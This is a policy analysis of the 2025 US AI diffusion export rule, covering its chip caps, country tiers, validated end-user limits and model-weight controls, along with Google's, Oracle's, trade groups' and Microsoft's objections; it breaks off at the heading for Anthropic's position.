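# Google's objections to the 2025 AI diffusion rule on chip exports

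## What the January 2025 rule would have done

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, was a US export regulation on advanced AI chips and AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, one week before the Biden administration left office. It would have limited the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. It would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Under President Trump, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

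Google and Anthropic, both American AI companies, gave the new administration opposite advice about the rule. Google objected to the burden on US cloud providers, which rent out computing power from their own data centres, while Anthropic urged the government to keep the rule and tighten it. Both positions depend on the rule's details, especially how many chips each cap allowed and what a company had to do to exceed it.

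### The earlier controls and their gaps

The diffusion rule extended controls that BIS introduced in October 2022. Those controls required a licence to send certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China or to certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign buyers. They also covered the machines that make such chips. According to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, the purpose was to stop foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI for weapons design, military planning and surveillance.

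A year later BIS revised the technical thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries of concern. It also closed a loophole by requiring a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This requirement still applies, although the diffusion rule is no longer enforced. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement still covers these companies' subsidiaries in third countries.

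A Chinese company could not legally escape the controls by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere, but BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries this way in a range of countries to which the controls did not otherwise apply. The problem seems to have been detection more than the law. A seller with a customer in one of those countries applied for a licence only if it knew the customer had a Chinese parent. Otherwise, BIS had no transaction to examine. BIS argued for a worldwide licence partly because officials would learn where the chips were, who held them and for what purpose.

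BIS also said that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, to any country raises the risk that they will be stolen or diverted to a country of concern, even when the buyer is vetted and the destination is an ally with strong export controls.

The chip controls also did not cover remote access, the export lawyers' term for using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. Customers who rent computing power this way never take possession of the chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* points out that the Federal Register notice of October 2023 already contained a warning that such rentals "may give China computational access to their equivalent 'supercomputers'". By January 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), companies from embargoed countries were increasingly using foreign data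 centres and cloud services. They did so because of the chip controls and because assembling large clusters through subsidiaries was costly and difficult.

The diffusion rule closed these gaps in the earlier controls, which rested on the judgement that even a small number of advanced chips is dangerous in the hands of certain militaries and intelligence services. It also addressed large numbers of chips in the hands of buyers to whom BIS had no particular objection. BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, and that leading developers planned to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. A thief could copy the resulting model weights and send them anywhere at once. BIS concluded that if the government could decide where large clusters were built and where the weights were stored, it could slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities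 without affecting most of the trade in AI.

BIS also gave reasons to allow exports of chips and models. Companies and researchers abroad cannot get the full benefit of advanced AI without large quantities of chips or access to the models. US developers might also need to build large clusters and store models outside the United States to serve foreign customers well. Most of the rule's complexity comes from trying to accommodate these needs as well as the reasons for restricting exports.

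### Counting chips

To compare chips of different designs, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for AI training, performs just under 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same.

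The strictest controls applied to any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. They also applied to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", which is TPP relative to chip area, was at least 5.92. An H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold. The definition applies regardless of who designed the chip, so it would also cover sufficiently powerful processors that a cloud provider designs for its own use.

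Two limits mattered most to ordinary buyers. A single buyer could receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A country outside the favoured group had a default allowance of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

### One licence requirement, three tiers

By default, the rule required a licence to export the controlled chips to any buyer in any country, to re-export them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them within a country. It also covered chips made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, and Gibson Dunn note that most advanced chips depend on at least some of these. Exceptions and lenient review policies removed much of this burden, though how much varied by country. Commentators grouped countries into three tiers, which Harithas (2025) labelled "first class", "coach" and "no ticket" in *The AI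 Diffusion Framework*.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners. Twelve of the partners in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) are European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let companies there buy chips without a licence or a cap if their headquarters and ultimate parent were also in Tier 1, so the German branch of a Singaporean company did not qualify.

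A Tier 1 buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside the tier, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models, unless BIS agreed. Only large buyers, those reaching a cumulative 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s), had to file the certificate with BIS.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. The rule kept the existing policy for chip exports to these places, under which BIS presumed that it should deny a licence. The same presumption applied to companies headquartered in Tier 3, wherever they operated.

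Tier 2 covered all the other countries, which were most of the world's countries. The law firm Gibson Dunn notes that it included Israel, Singapore and members of NATO and the European Union, as well as countries that US officials regard as smuggling risks. India, Switzerland and Poland were also in Tier 2. In the firm's reading, Washington did not think Tier 2 governments had yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those of Tier 1.

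A small buyer in Tier 2 could use the exception for Low Processing Performance (LPP), which allowed about 1,700 H100s a year. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the limit applied to the ultimate parent company across all its suppliers, so a buyer could not increase its allowance by splitting orders. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), describes these quantities as far below what is needed to train the most advanced models, and adds that sales through distributors did not qualify.

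Two further exceptions allowed ordinary commerce to continue. Advanced Compute Manufacturing let private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips to develop, produce or warehouse them before delivery. Advanced Computing Authorized, an older exception that BIS widened, covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

Larger orders needed a licence and were subject to a country cap. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the rule's operative text, BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 totalled 790,000,000 TPP, and would then apply a policy of denial. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. Purchases under LPP apparently did not count either, since BIS would add up only licensed items. Applicants had to show a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of a country's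 allowance on speculation. A government that gave the US suitable assurances could have its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent, but the list of such countries was empty when the rule came out.

### Why the rule reached cloud providers

Under US export law, a controlled item counts as exported when it leaves the country, even if nobody sells it. A US cloud provider that ships its own servers to its own building in Brazil is exporting them, and if it later moves them to Chile, it is re-exporting them. A worldwide licence requirement for chips would therefore also have restricted where cloud providers could build. It would have affected mainly American firms, because US companies already dominated the global market for cloud infrastructure (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

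A provider planning a data centre in a Tier 2 country could have applied for an ordinary licence. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips licensed to a company without special status counted against the host country's cap, so the provider would have shared the cap of 50,000 H100s with every other large buyer there. The rule's own text is less clear, because two consecutive paragraphs cover a case such as a US company's data centre in Brazil. The first sets a presumption of approval for exports to any company headquartered in Tier 1 and doesn't mention a cap, while the second applies the cap to exports to any Tier 2 destination.

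A buyer could get past the cap by becoming a "validated end user", meaning that BIS had vetted it in advance and it no longer needed a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule divided it into two types.

A National Validated End User (NVEU) could build in one named country and needed a separate authorization for each additional one. The status was open, with certain limitations, to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, but a company from a Tier 2 country could obtain it only if its government had an arrangement with Washington. Each holder had its own ceiling, which rose every quarter, from 633,000,000 TPP at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027 (about 320,000). According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained that these ceilings were about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size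 it expected the most advanced models to need. An NVEU's chips did not count towards the country cap, so one vetted company could eventually have held more than six times the country's default allowance.

The table sets the main quantities side by side, converted at 15,800 TPP per H100.

| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| LPP, per buyer per calendar year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
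| Tier 2 country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Tier 2 country with government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| NVEU, per company per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| NVEU, per company per country, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| NVEU, per company per country, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| NVEU, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

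A Universal Validated End User (UVEU) could build in many countries under a single authorization. Only companies with headquarters in Tier 1 were eligible, and the status was plainly made for the large cloud providers. It came with no fixed number of chips. The limits were shares of the company's total AI computing power, counting every controlled chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

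- A US company had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.
- No UVEU could place more than 25 percent outside Tier 1.
- No UVEU could place more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country.

A US provider with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them, and the remaining 250,000 in partner countries such as Japan or Germany. Because the limits were percentages of the provider's total, it would have had to build more at home to build more abroad. A site of 100,000 H100s in one Tier 2 country would have required a worldwide total of more than 1.4 million. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for this kind of location requirement.

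The percentages applied only to companies with UVEU status. As the rule was written, a US provider that wanted one very large site could have sought an NVEU for that country instead and been subject to the quarterly ceiling. Under the 7 percent limit, a company would have had to own about 4.6 million H100s to place 320,000 in one country.

The owner of the chips had to apply for UVEU status, and if another company operated them, that company needed the status too. BIS undertook to decide complete applications within 30 days, as appropriate. Holders had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a data centre in a new location, and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. They also had to report their chips at each site twice a year, remove Chinese producers' advanced chips and networking equipment from their supply chains, and accept audits.

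BIS used the same conditions to restrict rented computing power. Renting out a chip does not count as exporting it, so BIS attached the restriction to the owner's permission to have the chip. Without BIS's consent, a validated company could not train a model outside Tier 1 if the model was above the threshold for the weight control, or rent out chips to a customer from outside Tier 1 for such training. Fine-tuning was allowed if it used no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model. BIS also added a "red flag" to its compliance guidance for cloud providers in general. A provider that helped a customer from outside Tier 1 train a model above that threshold should ask whether the customer meant to export it, because the provider might otherwise be aiding a violation.

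The operative text reproduced by AGORA is narrower than Gibson Dunn suggests when it describes this as an attempt to close the rental loophole. The text expressly left providers free to rent out chips for inference, which means running a finished model, and to sell access to models through programming interfaces. A Chinese company that rented chips abroad to train a model below the threshold also faced no new general prohibition. Providers did have to prevent use by the military and intelligence services of embargoed countries, use for human rights abuses, and the uses that older export rules already forbade.

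### The control on model weights

The diffusion rule created the first export classification for AI model weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The National Law Review quotes it as covering the parameters of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS used training computation as a proxy for capability, which cannot be measured as directly.

Training a model at this threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a rate assumed here rather than taken from the rule. A buyer with one year's LPP allowance of 1,700 chips would need almost five years. A cluster of 50,000, the whole default allowance of a Tier 2 country, would need about two months, so the country cap did not put a model of that size physically out of reach. BIS expected the frontier to advance and aimed to keep Tier 2 countries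 behind it. It said the cap would let them develop any model short of that frontier.

The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights private, if training it had taken less computation than would be needed to match the best open-weight model. This applied even if the training had used more than 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. The Carnegie Endowment judged the requirements for weights less burdensome than leaked drafts had suggested.

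For the models that remained, the rule required a licence to send weights to any country. Companies headquartered in Tier 1 were exempt if they kept the weights outside Tier 3, in a facility that met set security standards. BIS would presume denial for everyone else. A US developer could have kept its best model in its own secure data centre in India to serve customers there, but it could not count on permission to give the weights to an Indian company. US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. The rule waived the weight licence in such cases for permanent regular employees of Tier 1 companies.

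The control would also have covered foreign developers. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the United States claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreigners make with American technology or equipment. BIS extended this to model weights by treating a foreign data centre with controlled chips as a plant and a model trained there as its product. If a French company had trained a closed-weight model above the threshold on such chips in Paris, the model would have been subject to US export law, and so would later fine-tuned or compressed versions of it. Gibson Dunn called this scope "breathtaking". The firm doubted that BIS could enforce the rule abroad and thought it unclear whether foreign developers would even learn of the claim, let alone comply with it.

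A data centre abroad could store model weights only if it met the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest grade in the US government's programme for approving cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor confirmed this every year. The rule barred windows in the server core areas and required either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Anyone with unescorted access needed vetting, and the operator was to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

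The operator had to store weights on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. It also had to work out how fast each interface to the weights needed to send out data in normal use, and block anything faster. This limit was meant to slow theft, since the weights of a large model are an enormous file. If even the normal rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, reviewed set of functions.

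These controls would not have affected customers who only used a model from abroad, because the rule placed no new restrictions on applications or on access through programming interfaces. BIS considered this one of the strategy's advantages, because controlling the physical location of clusters and weights would still let people all over the world use even the most advanced models.

### From publication to non-enforcement

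The diffusion rule was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It took effect on 13 January 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the security standards for data centres and model weights. Comments were also due by 15 May. The new administration therefore had almost four months to decide what to do with the rule before companies had to comply with most of it.

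The Carnegie Endowment thought parts of the rule looked more dramatic than they were, since most of the world's AI computing power was already in the United States. But it expected the rule to limit plans for large clusters in Tier 2 countries and to encourage companies to build at home. Ten days into Trump's term, Gibson Dunn told clients to prepare because it thought the concerns about China behind the rule would continue to drive policy under him.

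That forecast proved wrong on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, when BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. BIS promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that it also promised a replacement later. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that the agency's reasons included the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, pending formal rescission.

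## Google's case against the rule

Google objected to the diffusion rule in writing on 13 March 2025, two months before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply. The Trump administration had asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal AI policy. Google's twelve-page reply, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), covers electricity supply, research funding, copyright, patents, government procurement and state AI laws. Export controls take up two paragraphs, about 200 words, and only two sentences mention the diffusion rule.

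### What Google wrote and what it asked for

Google wrote that export controls can play an important role in national security, "but only if they are carefully crafted" to support legitimate market access for US businesses and to target the most pertinent risks. It objected that the Biden-era AI export rules, including the diffusion rule, may undermine the new administration's economic goals "by imposing disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". Google said it supported the security goals but was concerned that the effects "may be counterproductive".

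Google gave no evidence for either claim. It did not name a country where the caps would stop it from building, estimate a cost, or say which provision it found most burdensome. It also did not say what the burden was disproportionate to. In the next paragraph it warned against "undue competitive disadvantages for U.S. companies", so it probably meant that US providers would bear a larger burden than their foreign competitors, but it could also have meant that the burden was too large for the security gained.

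Its requests were mostly about how the government runs export controls:

- BIS should have adequate resources and modern methods, including AI tools to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers.
- The government should streamline export licensing.
- It should consider "wider ecosystem issues beyond limits on hardware exports", a phrase Google did not explain.
- It should work with other countries so that more of them comply.
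- It should build up energy supply and infrastructure at home, because Google thought export controls work best alongside such a strategy.

The government could have granted nearly all of Google's requests and kept the diffusion rule. In fact, BIS would have needed more money and faster procedures to run a worldwide licensing system. Google did not ask the administration to repeal the rule, raise the caps or move any country into Tier 1.

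Some press accounts made Google's position sound firmer than it was. Meyer (2025) compared the large AI companies' submissions in Fortune, in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, and wrote that Google "doesn't like the AI diffusion rule at all". OpenAI, by contrast, had proposed letting more countries join the top tier if they committed to "democratic AI principles". The legal journal Just Security reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted export controls that would not accelerate foreign AI development. Google's two paragraphs on export controls do not mention foreign AI development, although the company may have had it in mind when it wrote "counterproductive".

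Google also did not mention the licence requirement for model weights. Elsewhere in the submission, it asked the government to work with aligned countries on "appropriate security protocols for frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. That request is related to the theft of weights, a subject on which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has published. But the submission does not show what Google thought of the licence requirement.

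In a blog post about the submission, Google summarized its position in one sentence without naming the rule. It said the country needs export controls that protect national security and also "enable America to export and provide AI services in foreign markets". The reference to services fits Google's business, since it mostly rents out its chips rather than selling them.

### The detailed analysis Google promised

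In March Google said that it planned to send BIS "a more detailed analysis" of the rule by the comment deadline of 15 May. It is unclear whether it did. The Federal Register's entry for the rule (BIS, 2025) showed 67 comments on 17 May 2025 but does not name the commenters. Google does not appear to have published a comment, though others did. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April, asked the administration to preserve and strengthen the rule, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, posted its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*.

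Confidentiality would not fully explain why the docket has no comment from Google, because BIS told commenters who marked business information as confidential to submit a public version as well. Google may have dropped its plan to file after BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. A company preparing to file at the deadline would then have had little reason to finish.

The passage from March therefore seems to be the fullest public statement of Google's objection.

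### How the rule would have burdened a large provider

Google never explained the burden, so the steps below are an inference from the rule's text about what a large US cloud provider would have faced.

A provider of that size would almost certainly have wanted Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status, which replaced individual licences with limits on where the company kept its computing power. Suppose a US provider owned chips with the combined computing power of one million H100s, placed as follows:

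| Location | H100-equivalents | Share of total | UVEU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 600,000 | 60% | at least 50% |
| Other Tier 1 countries | 180,000 | 18% | none of its own |
| All Tier 2 countries | 220,000 | 22% | at most 25% |
| Largest single Tier 2 country (part of the 220,000) | 90,000 | 9% | at most 7% |

The provider meets the limits for the United States and for Tier 2 as a whole. It exceeds only the limit for a single country, by 20,000 chips.

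The simplest remedy would have been to give BIS 60 days' notice and then move those 20,000 chips elsewhere, possibly to another Tier 2 country with room for them. But the provider would have lost 22 percent of its capacity in what was presumably its most important Tier 2 market.

To keep all 90,000 chips in place, the provider would have needed roughly 286,000 more in other countries, for a total of about 1,286,000, of which 90,000 is 7 percent. Those 286,000 chips amount to 14 for each chip above the limit and nearly six times the default allowance of a Tier 2 country. At least 43,000 of them would have had to be in the United States to keep the American share at half, and no more than about 101,000 could have gone to other Tier 2 countries.

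The limit would also have constrained growth. A provider with exactly 7 percent of its chips in India could have doubled its capacity there only by doubling its worldwide total, regardless of demand in other countries.

The provider might have found ways around the limit. The UVEU percentages counted chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so as the rule was worded, it could have operated additional chips that a local company owned, if both had validated status. It could also have given up UVEU status and applied to be a National Validated End User (NVEU). The NVEU ceiling in late 2025 would have covered the 90,000, but the provider would then have needed a separate authorization for each other Tier 2 country. Keeping UVEU status and adding an NVEU for the one large site would probably not have worked, because the UVEU percentages covered all of a company's controlled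 chips.

The rule also offered no obvious way to ask for an exception to its condition on geographic shares. Other conditions that BIS attached to validated status barred companies from transferring chips to certain parties, or training the most advanced models in certain places, "without authorization from BIS". The condition on geographic shares contains no such phrase.

Construction at home would also have constrained a US provider that had reached the 50 percent limit, because it would have needed one new chip in the US for each new chip abroad. In the same submission, Google called a potential lack of new energy supply "the core constraint" on expanding AI infrastructure in the near term. It cited a projection that AI data centres would need nearly 40 more gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and said that US energy infrastructure and permitting appeared inadequate. A provider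 at the limit that could get power sooner in Poland than in Virginia would have had to wait for power in Virginia before adding chips in Poland. Google did not itself link energy supply to the 50 percent limit.

Besides keeping to the shares, validated companies had to meet many reporting and screening requirements. Their twice-yearly chip reports had to cover parent companies and subsidiaries, as well as chips lost through damage, failure, relocation or resale. When a company gave notice of a data centre in a new country, BIS could add conditions or require licences there.

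A validated company had to report stakes held by any organization based in Macau or an embargoed country, including China. A company whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 stock exchange could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, "whichever is lower". One percent of a trillion-dollar company is $10 billion, so the largest providers would have had to find and report any such stake of $1 million or more. They would also have had to add together the holdings of affiliated investors.

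BIS applied FedRAMP High and the physical security rules to validated companies' data centres generally, whether or not a site stored model weights. Anyone who had worked for a company based in an embargoed country, such as a Chinese phone maker, needed extra vetting before gaining unescorted access. The provider also had to plan the security of each shipment with its chip supplier and report thefts or tampering within 30 days.

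Customer screening might have been the most difficult part. To prevent the forbidden military, intelligence and surveillance uses, a validated provider had to check its users continually, log usage, keep records for five years and tell BIS if it failed to meet a requirement.

The restriction on renting out chips to train models above the weight-control threshold covered training "in whole or in part". A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer runs on them or whether the customer trains part of the same model elsewhere. But very few customers could have reached the threshold, because training a model of that size would have occupied 10,000 H100s for more than nine months. A provider could have started by checking its handful of largest customers.

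If a company committed a breach, BIS could revoke its validated status in one country or worldwide and deny it chips or licences. A breach at one data centre could therefore have interrupted deliveries to all the company's other data centres outside Tier 1.

### Google's own chips and its data centres abroad

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and uses them alongside Nvidia's. The rule's main threshold was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, regardless of who designed the chip, so using its own chips would not have exempted Google.

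Google lists the TPU v5p at 459 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 16 gives a TPP of about 7,300. Trillium, which Google made generally available in December 2024, performs 918 trillion, for a TPP of about 14,700, or 93 percent of an H100's. Both chips were well above the threshold. The older TPU v4, at 275 trillion operations, has a TPP of 4,400 and falls just below it. But the rule's performance-density test would still have covered the v4 if its area was under about 740 square millimetres, which it probably was. The exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres would not have applied, because these TPUs are designed for data centres.

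Google would have needed authorization to send its own TPUs to its own building in a Tier 2 country. Its TPUs would also have counted towards its worldwide total, which could have worked in its favour. The total included all the controlled chips in the corporate group, including those Google used for its own products and for training its Gemini models. Every such chip in the United States would have raised the number Google could place abroad for cloud customers. A provider that only rented out chips and had no large training clusters would have had a smaller total for the same amount of foreign business.

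Google also had a good deal of foreign business to protect. By early 2025, Google Cloud had regions, its name for the places where customers can rent its computing power, in twelve Tier 2 countries: Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, India, Singapore, Indonesia, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. If Google had spread its 25 percent share evenly among them, each would have had about 2 percent of its computing power, so the limit for Tier 2 as a whole might have mattered more than the 7 percent per-country limit. But Google does not publish how many AI chips it keeps in each region, so outsiders cannot tell how close it was to either limit.

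### What Oracle and the trade groups argued

Others in the industry objected in much more detail. Their objections help show what a cloud provider might have found burdensome, but Google did not sign them and may not have agreed with all of them.

Oracle, another large US cloud provider, objected before the rule was published. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president, criticised a draft on 5 January 2025 in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025). He agreed that the government should control some uses of AI chips abroad, such as modelling weapons of mass destruction and developing frontier models, but complained that the rule regulated the whole commercial cloud to reach them. Most AI chips in cloud data centres run ordinary features, such as fraud detection in a bank or recommendations in an online shop. The clusters that can train a frontier model use so much electricity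 that nobody could hide them, so he thought BIS should identify those clusters, find out who controlled them and regulate only them.

BIS was partly concerned that buyers would acquire chips in smaller lots and divert them, which the visibility of very large clusters would not prevent. Glueck answered that cloud providers watch their chips closely because the chips earn money, and that nobody could secretly divert dangerous numbers of them. That seems plausible for chips in Oracle's or Google's own data centers, but less so for chips that a manufacturer sells to a little-known company in a Tier 2 country, which the rule also covered.

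Glueck's most specific point was about existing data centres. Providers had built them over twenty years, choosing sites for their power and network connections and making commitments to customers. FedRAMP High was designed for the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. According to Glueck, thousands of commercial data centres, including the overwhelming majority of those in the United States, did not meet it and had no reason to. He predicted that the UVEU process would "fundamentally change the economics of data center deployment around the world".

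He also asked how the rule would treat arrangements other than a cloud company running its own building. Some banks keep cloud equipment in their own data centres, and some providers place their chips in buildings that other companies manage. Some governments want a "sovereign" cloud under national control, which is hard to reconcile with needing prior permission from Washington.

The published rule dealt with several of these complaints. It required both the owner and the operator of the chips to have validated status, which at least settled who had to apply. Chips that failed or were resold stopped counting towards the country and NVEU allowances, so replacing worn-out equipment would not have counted against them twice. Glueck had expected the rule to take effect 60 days after publication, but companies got about 120 days for most of it and a year for the FedRAMP High requirements. He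 had also thought the exception for small orders depended on country caps, but the final version gave every buyer its own allowance. His point about the cost of upgrading existing buildings still applied.

So did his complaint about consultation, at least in part. BIS described a year of discussions with experts across the US government and said officials had also consulted technical experts, but it did not claim to have negotiated the plan with cloud companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) said that it and four other trade associations had written to the Biden administration in December about the rule's reported content and "its rushed nature". It expected the rule to significantly affect US firms' ability to put advanced chips in data centres abroad.

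TechNet, another technology trade association, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a week after Google's submission. TechNet (2025) argued that the caps would not meet the computing needs of countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia, which had the money and motivation to look for other suppliers. Whether they could have found suitable chips elsewhere is important to the whole dispute.

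In the letter, TechNet also complained that exporters would have to add up worldwide sales data, including their foreign competitors' sales. This looks overstated. Under the exception for small orders, an exporter needed a certificate from the buyer stating how much the buyer had received from all suppliers. BIS itself would have counted the licences it issued against each country's cap. Exporters therefore did not need their competitors' sales records, though they might still have been unsure whether room remained under a cap.

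TechNet asked the administration to keep the rule's licence exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and chip manufacturing, its easier treatment of small purchases and its setting of conditions by country. It wanted clear security standards instead of computing thresholds, with larger allowances for countries that reached security agreements with the United States. It also asked for a system to monitor the global flow of advanced chips, more resources for BIS, and an end to the legal distinction between open and closed models. That distinction exempted open-weight models from the control on model weights, so removing it could have meant either dropping the control or extending it to open-weight models, and TechNet did not say which it wanted.

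In its letter, TechNet proposed that the burden of complying should stay below the cost of switching to AI systems from outside the United States and its partners. Google could have used this test to give "disproportionate" a measurable meaning. TechNet did not estimate either cost.

### Was the burden disproportionate?

Microsoft's statements are the best available evidence because the company runs a cloud business comparable to Google's and commented on the rule more than once. On the day BIS announced the rule, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company could "comply fully with this rule's high security standards" and still meet its customers' needs around the world. SiliconANGLE (2025), which quoted him, also cited an Associated Press report that the rule was not expected to make it harder for large cloud providers to build more AI data centres.

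Six weeks later, on 27 February, Smith asked the new administration to change the rule. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* calls for keeping the security standards and use restrictions but removing the quantity caps and the second-tier status of friendly countries. Smith wrote that customers in those countries worried about whether Microsoft could sell them enough computing power in future. He had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres in Poland, a Tier 2 country.

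The two statements are partly compatible. A company can meet a security standard today and still lose a sale because the customer doubts that it can expand in five years. But Smith's account weakens part of the case that the rule was too burdensome. He praised the strict requirements on data centre operators, which Glueck considered ruinous. He also said that more than half of the $80 billion Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year would go to the United States, where a "solid majority" of its computing power would remain. If so, the 50 percent requirement would not have constrained Microsoft in the near future. The company objected mainly to the limits on Tier 2.

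Those limits still left the largest US providers with more room than most of their local competitors. A single US provider with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in India. Apart from small yearly orders that needed no licence, Indian companies without special status would have had to share the national allowance of about 50,000. Glueck complained that officials in Washington defended the rule by saying it protected large US cloud companies from global competition, and he answered that "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way".

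This advantage would have depended on what foreign governments did. If India had reached an arrangement with the United States, an Indian company could have applied for NVEU status and held about 320,000 H100s in the country by 2027. That is more than four times the 70,000 allowed to the US provider, unless the provider had grown in the meantime. The Indian company would have faced similar security conditions, but would not have had to build most of its capacity in Tier 1.

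The rule put US companies at one clear disadvantage to providers from other Tier 1 countries, because only US companies had to keep half of their computing power at home. A Japanese provider could have kept 10 percent in Japan, 65 percent in other Tier 1 countries and 25 percent in Tier 2. If Google used "disproportionate" to mean that US companies were treated worse than foreign competitors, this difference is the strongest support for its claim in the rule's text. The requirement would have constrained a US provider only if it wanted more than a quarter of its chips in other Tier 1 countries as well as the full quarter in Tier 2.

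The rule would also have burdened mainly US companies, simply because they own most of the chips. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate includes Google's TPUs, though Epoch AI says its data do not cover every owner. Any effective limit on where large clusters can be built would burden these five companies the most in absolute terms, but that alone does not make the burden disproportionate.

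Smaller US providers arguably had a stronger case against the rule than Google did. A company with 200,000 H100-equivalents could have placed only 14,000 in any one Tier 2 country under UVEU status. It would also have had to pay for audits, staff vetting and compliance systems from much lower revenue, and some of those costs are not proportionally lower for a smaller company. Google had more total computing power, its own chips and experience with government cloud services.

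On the available evidence, the rule would have made Google's expansion in Tier 2 countries slower and more expensive, and might have limited it in one or two large markets. It is much harder to show that the rule would have put Google at a disadvantage to the competitors it actually faced there, since most of them would have had less access to chips. If Google instead meant that the burden was too great for the security gained, its case depends on how many chips the caps would have kept out of Chinese hands, which Google did not estimate.

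## Anthropic's case for keeping and tightening the rule

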